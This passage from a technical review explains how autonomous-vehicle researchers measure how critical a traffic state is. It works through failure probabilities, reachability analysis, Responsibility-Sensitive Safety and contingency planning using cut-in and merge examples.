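- v(s) = 0 if the episode has ended safely in s.
- v(s) = Σ p(x | s) v(s′) otherwise.

Here x is a disturbance (such as another driver braking), p(x | s) is its probability in state s, and s′ is the state that follows. The sum runs over all possible disturbances, so v(s) is the average failure probability of the states that may come next.

Take a chain of four states. A *clear* state leads to a *close* one with probability 0.01, a close state leads to an *imminent* one with probability 0.1, and an imminent state leads to a crash with probability 0.5. Otherwise the episode ends safely. The calculation starts from the crash and works backwards:

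- imminent: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- close: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05
- clear: 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

A million episodes that begin in the clear state would include, on average, 10,000 close states, 1,000 imminent states and 500 crashes. Counting imminent states would therefore give a tester twice as many events as counting crashes, and counting close states would give twenty times as many. Errors in the three probability estimates also multiply. If each probability were really twice its estimate, the failure probability of the clear state would be 0.004, eight times the original estimate.

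The definition also needs a time limit. If a vehicle began a new episode whenever the last one ended safely, it would eventually crash, and every state would have a failure probability of 1. After 1,000 episodes in the example, the chance of at least one crash is 39%. Testers can calculate the probability of failure within k steps by averaging the probabilities for k − 1 steps over the possible next states. With no steps left, the probability is 0 unless the vehicle has already failed. With a limit of two steps, the clear state in the chain has a failure probability of 0, because a crash takes three steps.

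The failure probability, unlike time to collision, accounts for the vehicle's policy and how other people tend to drive. For example, a cut-in at 15 m has a lower failure probability for a vehicle that brakes at once than for one that hesitates. The failure probability is also highest where a crash is certain, unlike the action gap.

### Computing the probability in traffic

For a small model, a computer can fill in a table of failure probabilities by *dynamic programming*, the same backward calculation as in the chain, repeated until the values stop changing. Corso and colleagues did this for a car turning left onto a two-lane road. They described each vehicle by one of 15 positions, one of 15 speeds, its lane and whether its turn signal was on, which makes 900 combinations. A computer can handle the 810,000 joint states of two vehicles, but five vehicles have about 6 × 10¹⁴, which is far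 too many.

They therefore split a five-vehicle scene into four pairs, each with the ego vehicle and one other, and computed a table for each pair. The split ignores effects involving three vehicles at once. In the cut-in, the ego vehicle can avoid the car in front by braking, and it may be safe from a truck close behind if it holds its speed. Each pair looks safe by itself, but braking for the car may cause the truck to hit the ego vehicle.

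To correct for this, Corso and colleagues trained a neural network on simulations of the whole scene. Its estimate is

ṽ(s) = w₀(s) v_base(s) + Σ wᵢ(s) vᵢ(s),

where vᵢ is the value for pair i, v_base is an estimate the network learns from scratch, and the weights w depend on the state and add up to 1. This lets the network concentrate on whichever vehicle matters most at the moment. But a weighted average can never exceed its largest input. If four drivers each posed an independent 5% risk, the true risk would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, while any average of the four pair values would be 5%. The learned term v_base has to supply the difference, and it gets no help from the tables in doing so.

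Corso and colleagues also reduced the number of disturbances by letting only one of the four other drivers deviate per step. Each driver could do one of seven things, such as braking a little harder or switching a turn signal, so this cut the number of possibilities per step from 2,401 to 28. Two drivers could no longer make a mistake at the same instant, but they could still do so one after the other, 0.18 seconds apart.

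The researchers then used the estimates to choose disturbances, favouring those that led to states with a high failure probability. With exact values, every simulated drive that could end in a crash would do so. With the estimates, 16.7% of drives crashed in a two-car version and 22.2% in the five-car version, compared with 0.8% and 0.11% when disturbances occurred at their assumed natural rates. The estimates therefore helped find crashes, but were probably far from exact. The researchers had no data on how often drivers do these things, so they made up the natural rates, assuming, for instance, that in each step a driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slowing by an extra 3 m/s².

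Other methods estimate the probability without a table. Westhofen and colleagues describe one that simulates many possible futures from the present state and calculates how likely a collision is across them. Another lists several likely paths for the ego vehicle and for every other road user, multiplies the probabilities of the two paths in each pair, and adds up the products for the pairs that collide. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that road users don't react to each other, which is least plausible in merging traffic.

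The more recent *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) starts with a physics formula for the safety margin a vehicle needs, given its reaction time, closing speed and available braking. A network can then adjust this margin to the context within set bounds. The bounds should help in unusual states that the training data did not cover. A separate part of the network estimates when a critical event would occur, and the method combines this time with the margin into a score from 0 to 1. The score measures how near the vehicle came to danger and for how long, not the probability of a crash.

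### Human judgement as a measure

People can often recognise a dangerous scene without being able to give a formula for it. Du and Driggs-Campbell used human labels to train a Bayesian neural network classifier, whose output varies from run to run when its uncertainty is high. Its inputs were the ego vehicle's action, the actions of the eight nearest vehicles, and the positions and speeds of the five nearest. They ran it many times on each new state, and used the mean output μ as the degree of danger and the variance σ² as the uncertainty.

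Their score for a state is (1 − σ²)βμ + σ²h, where h is a simpler measure derived from the distance to the car ahead and β puts μ and h on a similar scale. The formula is meant to rely on the distance when the network is unsure. However, the variance of a number between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25, so the network's estimate always gets at least three quarters of the weight.

The labels improved the search for crashes. In one of two test set-ups, 32% of the states leading up to a typical crash were unsafe under a published set of safe-distance rules when the search used the labels, compared with 21% when it used distance alone. This is better evidence than the researchers' other check, in which people again labelled the states, because the search was built to find states that people call dangerous.

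A yes-or-no label cannot distinguish a 5% chance of a crash from a 50% chance, and people may judge danger by what they could handle as drivers. Combining human and physical measures of risk may help. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) reports that its combined score identified vehicles in conflict at intersections and roundabouts, while warnings based on time to collision were sparse and late.

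### Near misses as crashes that almost happened

In everyday speech, a near miss is an event that would have been an accident if something small had gone differently. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, formalizes this idea in *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*. He assumes a function U that gives the desirability of every state. An event was a near miss if a slight change to the state or the action a few steps earlier would have led to a state with a far lower U than the one the system actually reached.

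This definition includes cases that proximity measures miss. Suppose the ego vehicle in the cut-in waits half a second and then brakes gently until the speeds match. The time to collision never falls below 2.5 seconds, so the event would not count under a 1.5-second threshold. But if the other driver had braked to a stop at 8 m/s² on entering the lane, the half-second delay would have caused a crash.

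Whether this makes the event a near miss depends on whether an emergency stop counts as a small change. That choice greatly affects how many events count as near misses. Laughter's measure assumes that the leader immediately brakes at 6 m/s² and that the follower continues as before for one second, then brakes equally hard. Two cars travelling at 20 m/s would need a gap of 20 m to avoid touching. On the Nanjing expressway, 13.6% of the moments that a 4-second time-to-collision threshold classed as safe would have ended in a collision under these assumptions. Drivers do not have near misses that often in the ordinary sense, because leaders rarely brake so hard without warning.

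The natural remedy is to weight each change by its probability. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) defines a near miss as a moment when the probability of a crash exceeded a threshold but no crash followed. The counterfactual definition then depends on the failure probability again, calculated for a past state, and so again requires a model of how people behave. Dietterich similarly says that detecting near misses requires a causal model, and he considers the problem under-studied.

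Researchers have tried several kinds of change to driver behaviour. *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) criticises proximity measures for not explaining what would turn a near-crash into a crash, and simulates driver errors to find out. *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving* (2020) gives the surrounding drivers different policies and averages the collision rate over the resulting simulations. The ego vehicle may use its own policy only if that average is below a set limit. *CounterScene* (2026) alters recordings of safe traffic so that one driver is no longer cautious. In one recording, a car from a side road yields to the ego vehicle, but in the altered version it keeps going and they collide.

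A collision of this kind shows that the safe outcome depended on the other driver, but not how often such a driver would fail to yield. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, faced the same difficulty when it simulated what would have happened if its safety drivers had not taken control. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) cautions that these simulations predict what could have happened, not exactly what would have, and that some of the simulated collisions might not have happened on the road. It suggests assigning probabilities to a range of human responses instead of simulating only one.

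## States from which a crash can no longer be avoided

Designers need to set a limit that the vehicle must not cross, and the vehicle must reach that limit while it can still avoid a collision. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, give the example of a car approaching a traffic jam at high speed. Accelerating causes no immediate collision, but it may bring the car to a state from which braking cannot stop it in time. Designers therefore try to compute where such states begin.

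### Inevitable collision states

The roboticists Fraichard and Asama called these states *inevitable collision states*. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) adapts their definition to aircraft flying close to mountains. An aircraft is in such a state if every path it could fly from there eventually enters forbidden space. A car can usually end its path safely by stopping, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so it needs at least one path that stays safe indefinitely.

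Other vehicles move, so the set of states from which a crash can no longer be avoided depends on what the designer assumes their drivers will do. Suppose that both cars in the cut-in can brake at up to 8 m/s² and that the ego vehicle cannot swerve. If the other driver holds 20 m/s, a collision becomes inevitable only when the gap falls below 1.6 m. If the other driver brakes fully to a stop, the limit is 14.1 m, the difference between the two cars' stopping distances. The actual gap of 15 m is slightly above this second limit, so a crash can still be avoided in either case.

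Testers often use a simpler criterion. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), which tests whether driving models react to objects inserted in their path, calls a collision unavoidable if no constant braking of up to 8 m/s² along the recorded path would prevent it within 4 seconds. At a look-ahead time of half a second, collisions were unavoidable in 22% of the cases in one test set and 28% in another. At longer look-ahead times, none were. A car half a second away from a stationary object can stop in time only if it is travelling at less than 8 m/s (29 km/h). A faster car would have to swerve, which the criterion does not cover.

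Another approach uses a human driver as the standard. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) simulates a skilled and attentive driver, and treats a collision as reasonably preventable if that driver would crash less than half the time. The simulated driver crashed in 24 of 10,000 cut-ins and in 9 of 10,000 cases where the car ahead braked. An automated vehicle that reacts faster could presumably avoid some of these crashes, so "not preventable" in this sense doesn't mean physically unavoidable.

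### A game against the other driver

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes which states are safe when the other driver may do the worst thing possible within set limits. Its mathematics comes from the theory of differential games, as the tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains. A designer has to specify the state variables, how they change, which states are failures and what the opponent is able to do. The opponent is the disturbance, which may be another driver or the grip of the road. Bajcsy, in the lecture *Safety & Uncertainty in Human-Robot Interaction*, then sets out the calculation roughly as follows:

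1. Give each state x a margin ℓ(x) that is negative in failure states. In the cut-in, this can be the gap between the bumpers, with an overlap counted as a negative gap.
2. Let the vehicle and the disturbance play a game over the smallest margin ever reached. The vehicle tries to make it as large as possible and the disturbance tries to make it as small as possible. The outcome is the value V(x) = max min [smallest ℓ(xₜ) over all t ≥ 0], where the maximum runs over the vehicle's strategies and the minimum over the disturbance's.
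3. Take all states with V(x) ≥ 0 as the safe set. From any other state, the disturbance can force a failure whatever the vehicle does.

A computer finds V by working backwards, much as Corso and colleagues computed failure probabilities, except that it takes the worst disturbance at each step instead of averaging over all of them. With time divided into steps, the rule is

V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max min V(x′)},

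where x′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the vehicle's actions and the minimum over the disturbances.

In the cut-in, the worst the other driver can do is brake to a stop at 8 m/s², and the ego vehicle's best response is to do the same. The cars end up 0.9 m apart, so V is 0.9 m and the state is safe. If the ego vehicle instead holds its speed for one 0.75-second step while the other driver brakes, there is still a 9 m gap at the end of the step. The other car will stop after another 12.3 m, so the ego vehicle has 21.3 m to stop but needs 39.1 m, and V is now −17.8 m. If the ego vehicle had braked fully during that step, V would still be 0.9 m.

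A *safety filter* uses this calculation while the vehicle drives. Well inside the safe set, any policy may choose the actions, even an unverified neural network. Near the edge, the filter replaces the policy's choice with the action that keeps V from becoming negative. Bajcsy and Fisac describe another kind of filter, which simulates what may follow from an action and rejects the action if the simulation ends in a violation. The cut-in leaves less than a twentieth of a second to spare, so either kind of filter would need a larger buffer if it checked the state only ten times a second.

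The size of the safe set depends largely on the limits placed on the disturbance, which includes the actions of other drivers. If those limits included every manoeuvre that neighbouring cars could physically make, almost no state on a busy highway would count as safe, so the designer has to exclude some of those manoeuvres.

### Grids and neural networks

The traditional method stores V at every point of a grid over the state variables. *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) notes that the stored values also determine the vehicle's best action and the worst disturbance. But the memory the grid needs grows quickly with the number of variables. The cut-in has three variables, the gap and two speeds, so with 100 values for each, the grid has a million points. Bajcsy describes one car by four numbers, for its position, speed and heading. Two such cars need eight,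 which makes 10¹⁶ grid points, or about 40 petabytes at four bytes each. Measuring one car's position relative to the other removes a few variables, but a third car adds at least as many.

Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put the practical limit of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability at about five dimensions. When a system splits into parts that don't affect each other, they exceed that limit without losing accuracy by solving each part separately and combining the results. A car's forward and sideways motion do not split so cleanly because, as Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) observe in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, any grip the tyres use for turning is unavailable for braking. This interaction matters most when a driver brakes and swerves at once, which is when the calculation is needed.

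Neural networks can replace the grid. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) builds on DeepReach, which trains a network to approximate V. Other methods train the vehicle's policy against a learned opponent. These methods can handle more variables than a grid can, but the network may be wrong in any state. In the cut-in, an error of one metre could cause a safe state to be classified as unsafe, or the reverse.

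Testing the network on random states only partly restores the guarantee. If it makes no dangerous error in 10,000 of them, the error rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. But the original guarantee held even against an opponent who would seek out the states where the network makes such errors. A designer can subtract an allowance for error from every estimate of V, which makes the vehicle safer if the allowance is large enough, but also more conservative.

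### A safe distance in one formula

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduces Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that does not use a grid. RSS turns common-sense rules such as "do not hit someone from behind" and "do not cut in recklessly" into conditions that a computer can check. The three researchers, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, wanted a proof because they thought it would take some 30 billion miles of driving to demonstrate a fatality rate of one in a billion hours. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes each RSS rule as a condition on the present state paired with a response that keeps the vehicle safe if the response starts while the condition holds.

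For a car following another, the condition is a minimum distance:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B,

or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to a during that time and then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car may cover before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

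With a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 8 m/s² for the other car, the rule requires a gap of 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 25 = 72.25 m for the cut-in. The actual gap of 15 m violates the rule, although the time to collision of 3 seconds did not seem urgent and the reachability calculation classed the state as safe. The three results differ because they rest on different assumptions.

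| The other car | The ego vehicle | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Holds 20 m/s | Brakes at once at 8 m/s² | 1.6 m |
| Brakes at 4 m/s² | Brakes at once at 8 m/s² | 3.1 m |
| Brakes at 8 m/s² | Brakes at once at 8 m/s² | 14.1 m |
| Brakes at 8 m/s² | Accelerates for 0.5 s, then brakes at 8 m/s² | 30.0 m |
| Brakes at 8 m/s² | Accelerates for 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s² | 72.3 m |

Time to collision, like the first row, is based on the other driver holding 20 m/s. RSS allows for the other driver making an emergency stop at any moment, which alone raises the required distance to 14.1 m. The rest of the increase comes from assumptions about the ego vehicle, mainly that it may brake only half as hard as the other car.

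A proof by induction shows that a car obeying the rule never hits the one in front. The car starts driving only when its distance is safe. If the distance later falls to the minimum, the car must brake at b or harder once the response time is over, as the formula assumes. By the definition of d, it then either regains a safe distance or stops without a collision. If it stops, it may not start again until the distance is safe, and the same argument then applies again.

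The rule needs no grid because it can treat each neighbouring car separately. The ego vehicle calculates the maximum safe acceleration with respect to each neighbour and uses the lowest value. This works because the rules never require a car to speed up for someone behind it. If a truck is following closely when the ego vehicle has to brake for the cut-in, RSS makes the truck driver responsible if the truck hits the ego vehicle, but does not prevent the crash.

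### What the proof covers

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) shows how Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) can serve as a safety filter. The main controller drives until the RSS condition fails. A simpler controller then carries out the proven response, and the main controller takes over again once the condition holds with a margin. The proof applies only if the response begins while the condition still holds, but a cut-in can break the condition before the ego vehicle can respond.

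When a car cuts in, RSS requires its driver to stop moving sideways, because the cars were safe while they were in different lanes. The ego vehicle must still make an evasive manoeuvre if it can do so without causing another crash, and Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* expects moderate braking. The ego vehicle may plan this manoeuvre on the assumption that the other car keeps its present acceleration. If the ego vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² and the other driver holds 20 m/s, the gap shrinks to 8.75 m and then widens. After 5 seconds, the ego vehicle has slowed to 15 m/s and is 15 m behind, which just satisfies the formula. But if the other driver brakes to a stop at 8 m/s² on entering the lane, an ego vehicle with a 0.5-second response time hits the other car. Under RSS, the other driver is responsible for that crash. RSS guarantees only that the ego vehicle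 will not *cause* an accident, so it can still be involved in one.

Even the weaker promise depends on the parameters. Koopman and colleagues, one of whom worked at Intel, which funded the study, list ways real driving conditions can violate them. The car ahead may hit a boulder and stop faster than any brakes would allow. It may swerve and reveal a much slower vehicle. The ego vehicle's brakes may overheat, or its tyres may run over ice while the car in front brakes on a cleared strip of the same road. For two cars at 25 m/s, they calculate safe following distances from 1.4 m, if the follower has excellent brakes and the leader poor ones, to 727 m, if the follower is on ice and there is no limit on how hard the leader can brake.

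The proof also assumes correct measurements of distance and speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing errors separately, by requiring at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. They estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensing, because each subsystem can fail much more often than the two may fail together. If each fails independently in one hour out of 32,000, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This calculation would be wrong if fog blinded both at once, so it requires very good evidence that their failures are independent.

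Braun (2018), in *Minimum safe distance*, corrected a small error that an engineer at a car-parts company had found in the original derivation of the formula. Koopman and colleagues then showed that the formula can miss a collision midway through braking, because it compares only the places where the cars stop. Suppose that the ego vehicle in the cut-in brakes at once at 8 m/s² and the other car at 4 m/s². The ego vehicle would stop in 39 m and the other car in 50 m, so the formula requires no gap. But the ego vehicle is faster for the first 1.25 seconds and gains 3.1 m, so the cars collide if the gap is smaller than that. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the rear car brakes less strongly than the front one. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also suggest assuming stronger braking for automated cars, which makes the excluded case more likely.

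### The charge of excessive caution

Worst-case bounds can make a vehicle useless in traffic. Bajcsy shows a robot car that gives up a merge because the human driver *could* block it, even when that driver yields. With the parameters used for the cut-in, RSS requires 58 m between two cars at 25 m/s, or 2.3 seconds, while the "normal" driver in Sunberg and Kochenderfer's simulation prefers 1.5 seconds. A 5 m car keeping the RSS distance both ahead and behind needs a 121 m gap to merge. In dense traffic, other drivers would probably move into a gap that large, and each one would violate the required distance and force the vehicle to drop back again.

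Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues share the worry and reply that RSS does not assume the true worst case. With no limit on how hard the car ahead may brake, the vehicle would have to treat every car as if it were standing still, and the cut-in would require 97 m. They also hold that a careful car may change lanes even if others have to adjust, and RSS lets it move in ahead of another car as long as that car can still brake in time. Shashua defends this in Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018), arguing that merging requires negotiation and that a car waiting for an opening can block everyone behind it.

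This reply is fairly convincing for slow traffic, since the same parameters require only 14 m at 10 m/s. At highway speeds, its strength depends entirely on the parameter values, which Mobileye wants industry and standards bodies to agree on, probably with regulators' help. Mobileye also claims that RSS lets a car drive assertively while staying cautious about blame. The original paper more openly describes the parameters as controlling a trade-off between how often the assumptions hold and how useful the car is.

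Koopman and colleagues would reduce the caution by dividing the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive itself, into many small regions. One might be a flat, dry, divided highway at 54–56 mph. Each region has its own worst case, so a car with good brakes on a dry road might keep 40 m from the car ahead at 25 m/s, without allowing for ice. The proof still holds within each region, but the vehicle may misidentify the region it is in. If it failed to notice a patch of ice, it would be following much too closely.

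A third approach limits the disturbance to what the other driver is likely to do. Bajcsy describes filters that use a prediction model to exclude actions with a probability below some threshold, and that return to the full range when the driver stops behaving as predicted. If the model excludes braking harder than 4 m/s² in the cut-in, the gap needed falls from 14.1 m to 3.1 m. But the guarantee then depends on the prediction being right. If the driver brakes at 8 m/s² while the gap is between those two values, the cars will collide before the filter can adapt.

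### Safe-distance filters in simulated traffic

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a filter based on a similar safe distance. Their simulated car can speed up, slow down, hold its speed or change lanes. At each step, the filter rules out the actions it classifies as unsafe based on the distances to the cars in front and behind in both lanes, and up to 11 neural networks choose from the rest. The car had no collisions in 1,000 multi-lane drives of at most 40 seconds each. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such drives end in a collision. The drives covered less than 300 km altogether, so they provide little evidence about how the car compares with human drivers.

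The researchers then made some cars in the next lane force their way across when the ego vehicle came near. Each could do this once per drive, with a probability of at most 1 in 9. With the filter, the ego vehicle crashed in 13.4% of these drives. A high rate is unsurprising, since no safe-distance rule can guarantee safety when a car appears inside the safe distance. The filter's rules may also have contributed. If the cars in front and behind are both too close and the next lane is blocked, the ego vehicle can only hold its speed. In the cut-in with a truck close behind, the ego vehicle would keep closing on the car ahead.

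How a filter intervenes seems to matter as much as the distance it enforces. In two-lane traffic with forced lane changes, the full system avoided collisions in 92.9% of drives, compared with 5% for an unfiltered policy and 38% for an earlier filter that tried the policy's actions in order of preference until one passed a safe-distance check. In ordinary merging, a method that handed control to a rule-based driver avoided collisions in 48% of drives, compared with 97% for the unfiltered policy. The same method reached 85% in merges with forced lane changes, which were supposed to be harder, so its low score in ordinary merging may be an artifact of the set-up.

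The tests were also easy, because the simulator gave the car the exact positions and speeds of its neighbours and the car never drove faster than 10 m/s. It still failed to complete about one ordinary merge in ten and missed one exit in five, although it had no collisions in either task. Yan and colleagues do not report how many of these failures were due to the filter's caution.

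## How other people's behaviour changes which states are critical

A safe-distance rule uses the same assumptions for every driver, but whether a cut-in is critical depends on what the other driver does next. The same cut-in is harmless if that driver holds 20 m/s and critical if they are about to stop for a queue at an exit. The positions and speeds at that moment are identical, so any measure based only on them gives the same result for both cases.

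The other driver matters even more when the ego vehicle is the one cutting in. Suppose it enters a lane at 20 m/s, 15 m ahead of a car doing 25 m/s, and traffic in front keeps it from speeding up. The driver behind has 3 seconds to slow down by 5 m/s. Most people would do so without hesitation, but if this driver does nothing, the cars collide. Whether the ego vehicle classifies the merge as safe depends on how its designers model that driver.

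### Three models of the driver behind

The most cautious model, used in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, treats the driver as an opponent. No plan makes the merge safe against an opponent who keeps going at 25 m/s, since even a 100 m gap would close in 20 seconds. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (Christie and Losey) lets the designer limit the range of human actions the robot prepares for. Its tests used drones flying near people, so the results are weak evidence about traffic.

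*Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game* (2020) presents a planner that treats the other driver as hostile only during the part of the plan when hostile behaviour is most likely. If the driver behind speeds up at 2 m/s² for one second and then brakes at 3 m/s², the merge needs a gap of 14.2 m, so 15 m is enough. If the hostile phase lasts two seconds, the merge needs 27.5 m, so the designer has to justify assuming the longer phase.

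A second model treats the driver as a random process learned from recordings. The vehicle predicts a range of paths that should contain the driver's actual path with probability 1 − δ, and it stays out of that range. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, found that published methods used a δ of 0.001 or more. If each 10-second plan carries a risk of 0.001, the vehicle violates its safety condition about once every three hours. Cheng and colleagues estimate that δ is below 10⁻⁷ for human drivers and argue that autonomous vehicles need 10⁻⁸.

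They then used drone recordings of German highways to check whether learned models are accurate at such low probabilities. They made the test easy by giving each model the driver's intended lane, using only situations similar to those in its training data, and checking its predictions over only two seconds. Models based on the bell curve were adequate for events with a probability of 1 in 100 or more. For rarer events, the learned models' probabilities were often wrong by several orders of magnitude, and combining up to four bell curves did not help. A bell-curve model made conservative enough for δ ≈ 10⁻⁷ also predicted that a car might be in either neighbouring lane, leaving no room to drive beside it.

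Suppose that drivers recorded in the merge example respond by braking at 2 m/s² on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s². Not braking is five standard deviations from the mean, so it has a probability of about 3 in 10 million under a normal distribution. If 1 driver in 10,000 is looking at a phone and doesn't brake, the true probability is about 350 times higher. More data would eventually expose the error, but by the rule of three, supporting a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per merge would take 300 million recorded merges without a failure.

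Neither model lets the driver respond sensibly to what the vehicle does. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues addressed this in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), and many planners now treat driving as a game between people with their own aims. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common leader–follower version. The vehicle works out the other driver's best response to each plan it could adopt, then picks the plan with the best result. In the merge, the driver behind would rather slow by 5 m/s than crash, so the vehicle goes ahead.

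A planner that predicts how a driver will respond to the vehicle works only if it is right about what the driver wants and has noticed. Zheng and colleagues say that such planners are highly sensitive to errors in the aims they assume, and that the usual leader–follower planner plans for only one response. A merge can also have two stable outcomes, with either the vehicle or the driver going first, and neither brakes if each expects the other to give way.

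### A driver who will at least brake

Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, assume much less. They let the person do anything in ordinary driving and rely on basic evasive action only when a crash threatens. The designer specifies a *backup action* for the vehicle that other people expect it might take, such as braking gradually in a straight line. The designer also specifies a *human backup set*, a range of evasive actions such as braking at some minimum rate while steering a little, and assumes that the person will take at least one of them when necessary.

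Any controller can then drive the vehicle, with a shield checking each action before the vehicle takes it:

1. Work out the state to which the proposed action leads.
2. From there, assume that the vehicle takes its backup action at every step and the person takes any action in the human set. Compute a region that contains every state that could follow.
3. If the region contains no collision and both cars have come to rest by the end, allow the proposed action. Otherwise, take the backup action now.

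The region is deliberately too large, so the shield may reject a safe action but will not approve one that fails the test.

Suppose the backup action in the merge is braking at 2 m/s², and the designers assume drivers will brake at 3 m/s² or more. If both cars start braking at the same time, the gap shrinks by 12.5 m before their speeds match, so the shield allows the merge at 15 m. If the designers assume only 2.5 m/s², the merge needs 25 m and the shield blocks it. Adding a one-second reaction time to the 3 m/s² case would raise the 12.5 m to 30.5 m. Whether the shield allows the merge therefore depends heavily on a judgement about what ordinary drivers do, which people can inspect and dispute.

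Inala and colleagues prove that the vehicle never collides with a person who meets three conditions. The person always avoids a crash if they can, allows for the vehicle taking its backup action, and takes an action from the human set whenever they cannot be sure of staying safe. The vehicle must also start from a safe state, which in their driving example means that both cars are stationary. They call this property "safety modulo fault". Unlike Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, it does not assign blame, and the designer is responsible for choosing conditions that reasonable drivers meet. A driver looking at a phone does not meet them, so the proof does not cover this case, which the bell curve also missed.

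The shield was tested in simulated merging, crossing and left-turn tasks, on a controller that ignores people and heads straight for its goal. The shield's design assumed that people would brake at least half as hard as the vehicle. In 100 simulations with simulated people, the shielded controller had no collisions and was only slightly slower than the same controller without the shield. A comparison planner, which tries to avoid collisions by predicting that everyone will keep their present speed, was much slower and still had some collisions.

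When 18 real people controlled the other car from a keyboard, the shielded controller was still much faster than the comparison planner but was now somewhat less safe. Inala and colleagues had tuned the shield to be as aggressive as possible without hitting the simulated people, and they say that more cautious settings would fix the problem. That is plausible, but those settings would also reduce the speed advantage. The participants were told to put safety first and try to reach their goal before the robot. People racing in a simulator may break the three conditions more often than drivers who could be hurt, so the test is probably harsher than normal traffic in this respect.

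### The frozen robot

A vehicle that does not account for how people respond to it may identify no safe action. This is called the *frozen robot problem*, a name that Zheng and colleagues trace to a 2010 paper by Trautman and Krause.

Two cars are driving at 25 m/s with 37.5 m between them. The ego vehicle wants to merge between them and predicts that each might accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s², regardless of what the ego vehicle does. After t seconds, the front car could be ½t² metres further back than at constant speed and the rear car ½t² metres further forward, so only 37.5 − t² metres are certain to stay free. After 5.7 seconds, that space is too short for a 5 m car. A planner that requires a safe path for the next six seconds will therefore reject this gap and others like it, even though people routinely merge on this road.

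An autonomous vehicle can get stuck waiting to merge if its planner assumes that the driver behind a gap is equally likely to close it whether or not a car is already there. Better sensors would not help, because the uncertainty is about what the driver will do next. Some planners instead predict the vehicle's path and other people's paths together, which allows for people making room. Cheng and colleagues mention one such method, which uses a mixture of Gaussian distributions, but their tests suggest that it would still misjudge rare behaviour. The method can therefore get the vehicle moving without showing that the vehicle is safe enough.

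### One first move, several continuations

*Contingency planning* is another way to avoid freezing. The vehicle prepares a separate plan for each thing the other driver might do, but all the plans start with the same move because the vehicle cannot yet determine which will happen. Zheng and colleagues call the shared part the trunk and the separate parts that follow it the branches.

Suppose that in the original cut-in the other driver will either hold 20 m/s or brake to a stop at 4 m/s², and that the ego vehicle can tell which after one second. If the ego vehicle holds its speed for that second and the other driver brakes, even full braking at 8 m/s² comes too late. Braking at 2 m/s² during that second keeps the ego vehicle safe in both cases. If the other driver brakes, it can still stop with 2.9 m to spare, and if the other driver holds 20 m/s, it needs only another 0.4 m/s² of braking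 to match speeds.

A planner limited to one fixed plan for both cases would have to brake the vehicle at 4.8 m/s² to a standstill, even if the other driver never braked. Zheng and colleagues describe such a plan as typically too conservative, because it doesn't account for the information the vehicle will gather along the way.

The result depends on how soon the vehicle recognises the braking. If that took two seconds, the same gentle start would end in a collision. Many planners fix this time in advance, which Zheng and colleagues warn can make them too cautious or too slow to react. The branches also have to include whatever actually happens. If the ego vehicle also had to prepare for an emergency stop at 8 m/s², it would have to brake fully at once, and branching would no longer help. Designers can leave out such unlikely cases, but then they have to decide how much risk the vehicle may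 take.

### A limit on the time spent too close

Planners often express that decision as a maximum probability of violating a safety margin. *Using Uncertainty Data in Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning* (2019) shows that a planner's behaviour under the same 5% limit can depend heavily on whether it has exact statistics for the other car's motion. With exact statistics, the planner passed the car narrowly and violated the margin in about 0.3% of cases. When it had to estimate the statistics from samples, it braked sharply in the same scene and never violated the margin. In both cases it was much more cautious than the limit required.

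A risk limit can also allow more risk than it seems to. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) points out that a vehicle keeps replacing its plan, and that in some planners each new plan can use the full limit again in its first step. With a limit of 1% and a new plan every second, the risk over a minute could reach 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. The paper's method instead limits the total risk over an interval, and the limit depends on the interval's length.

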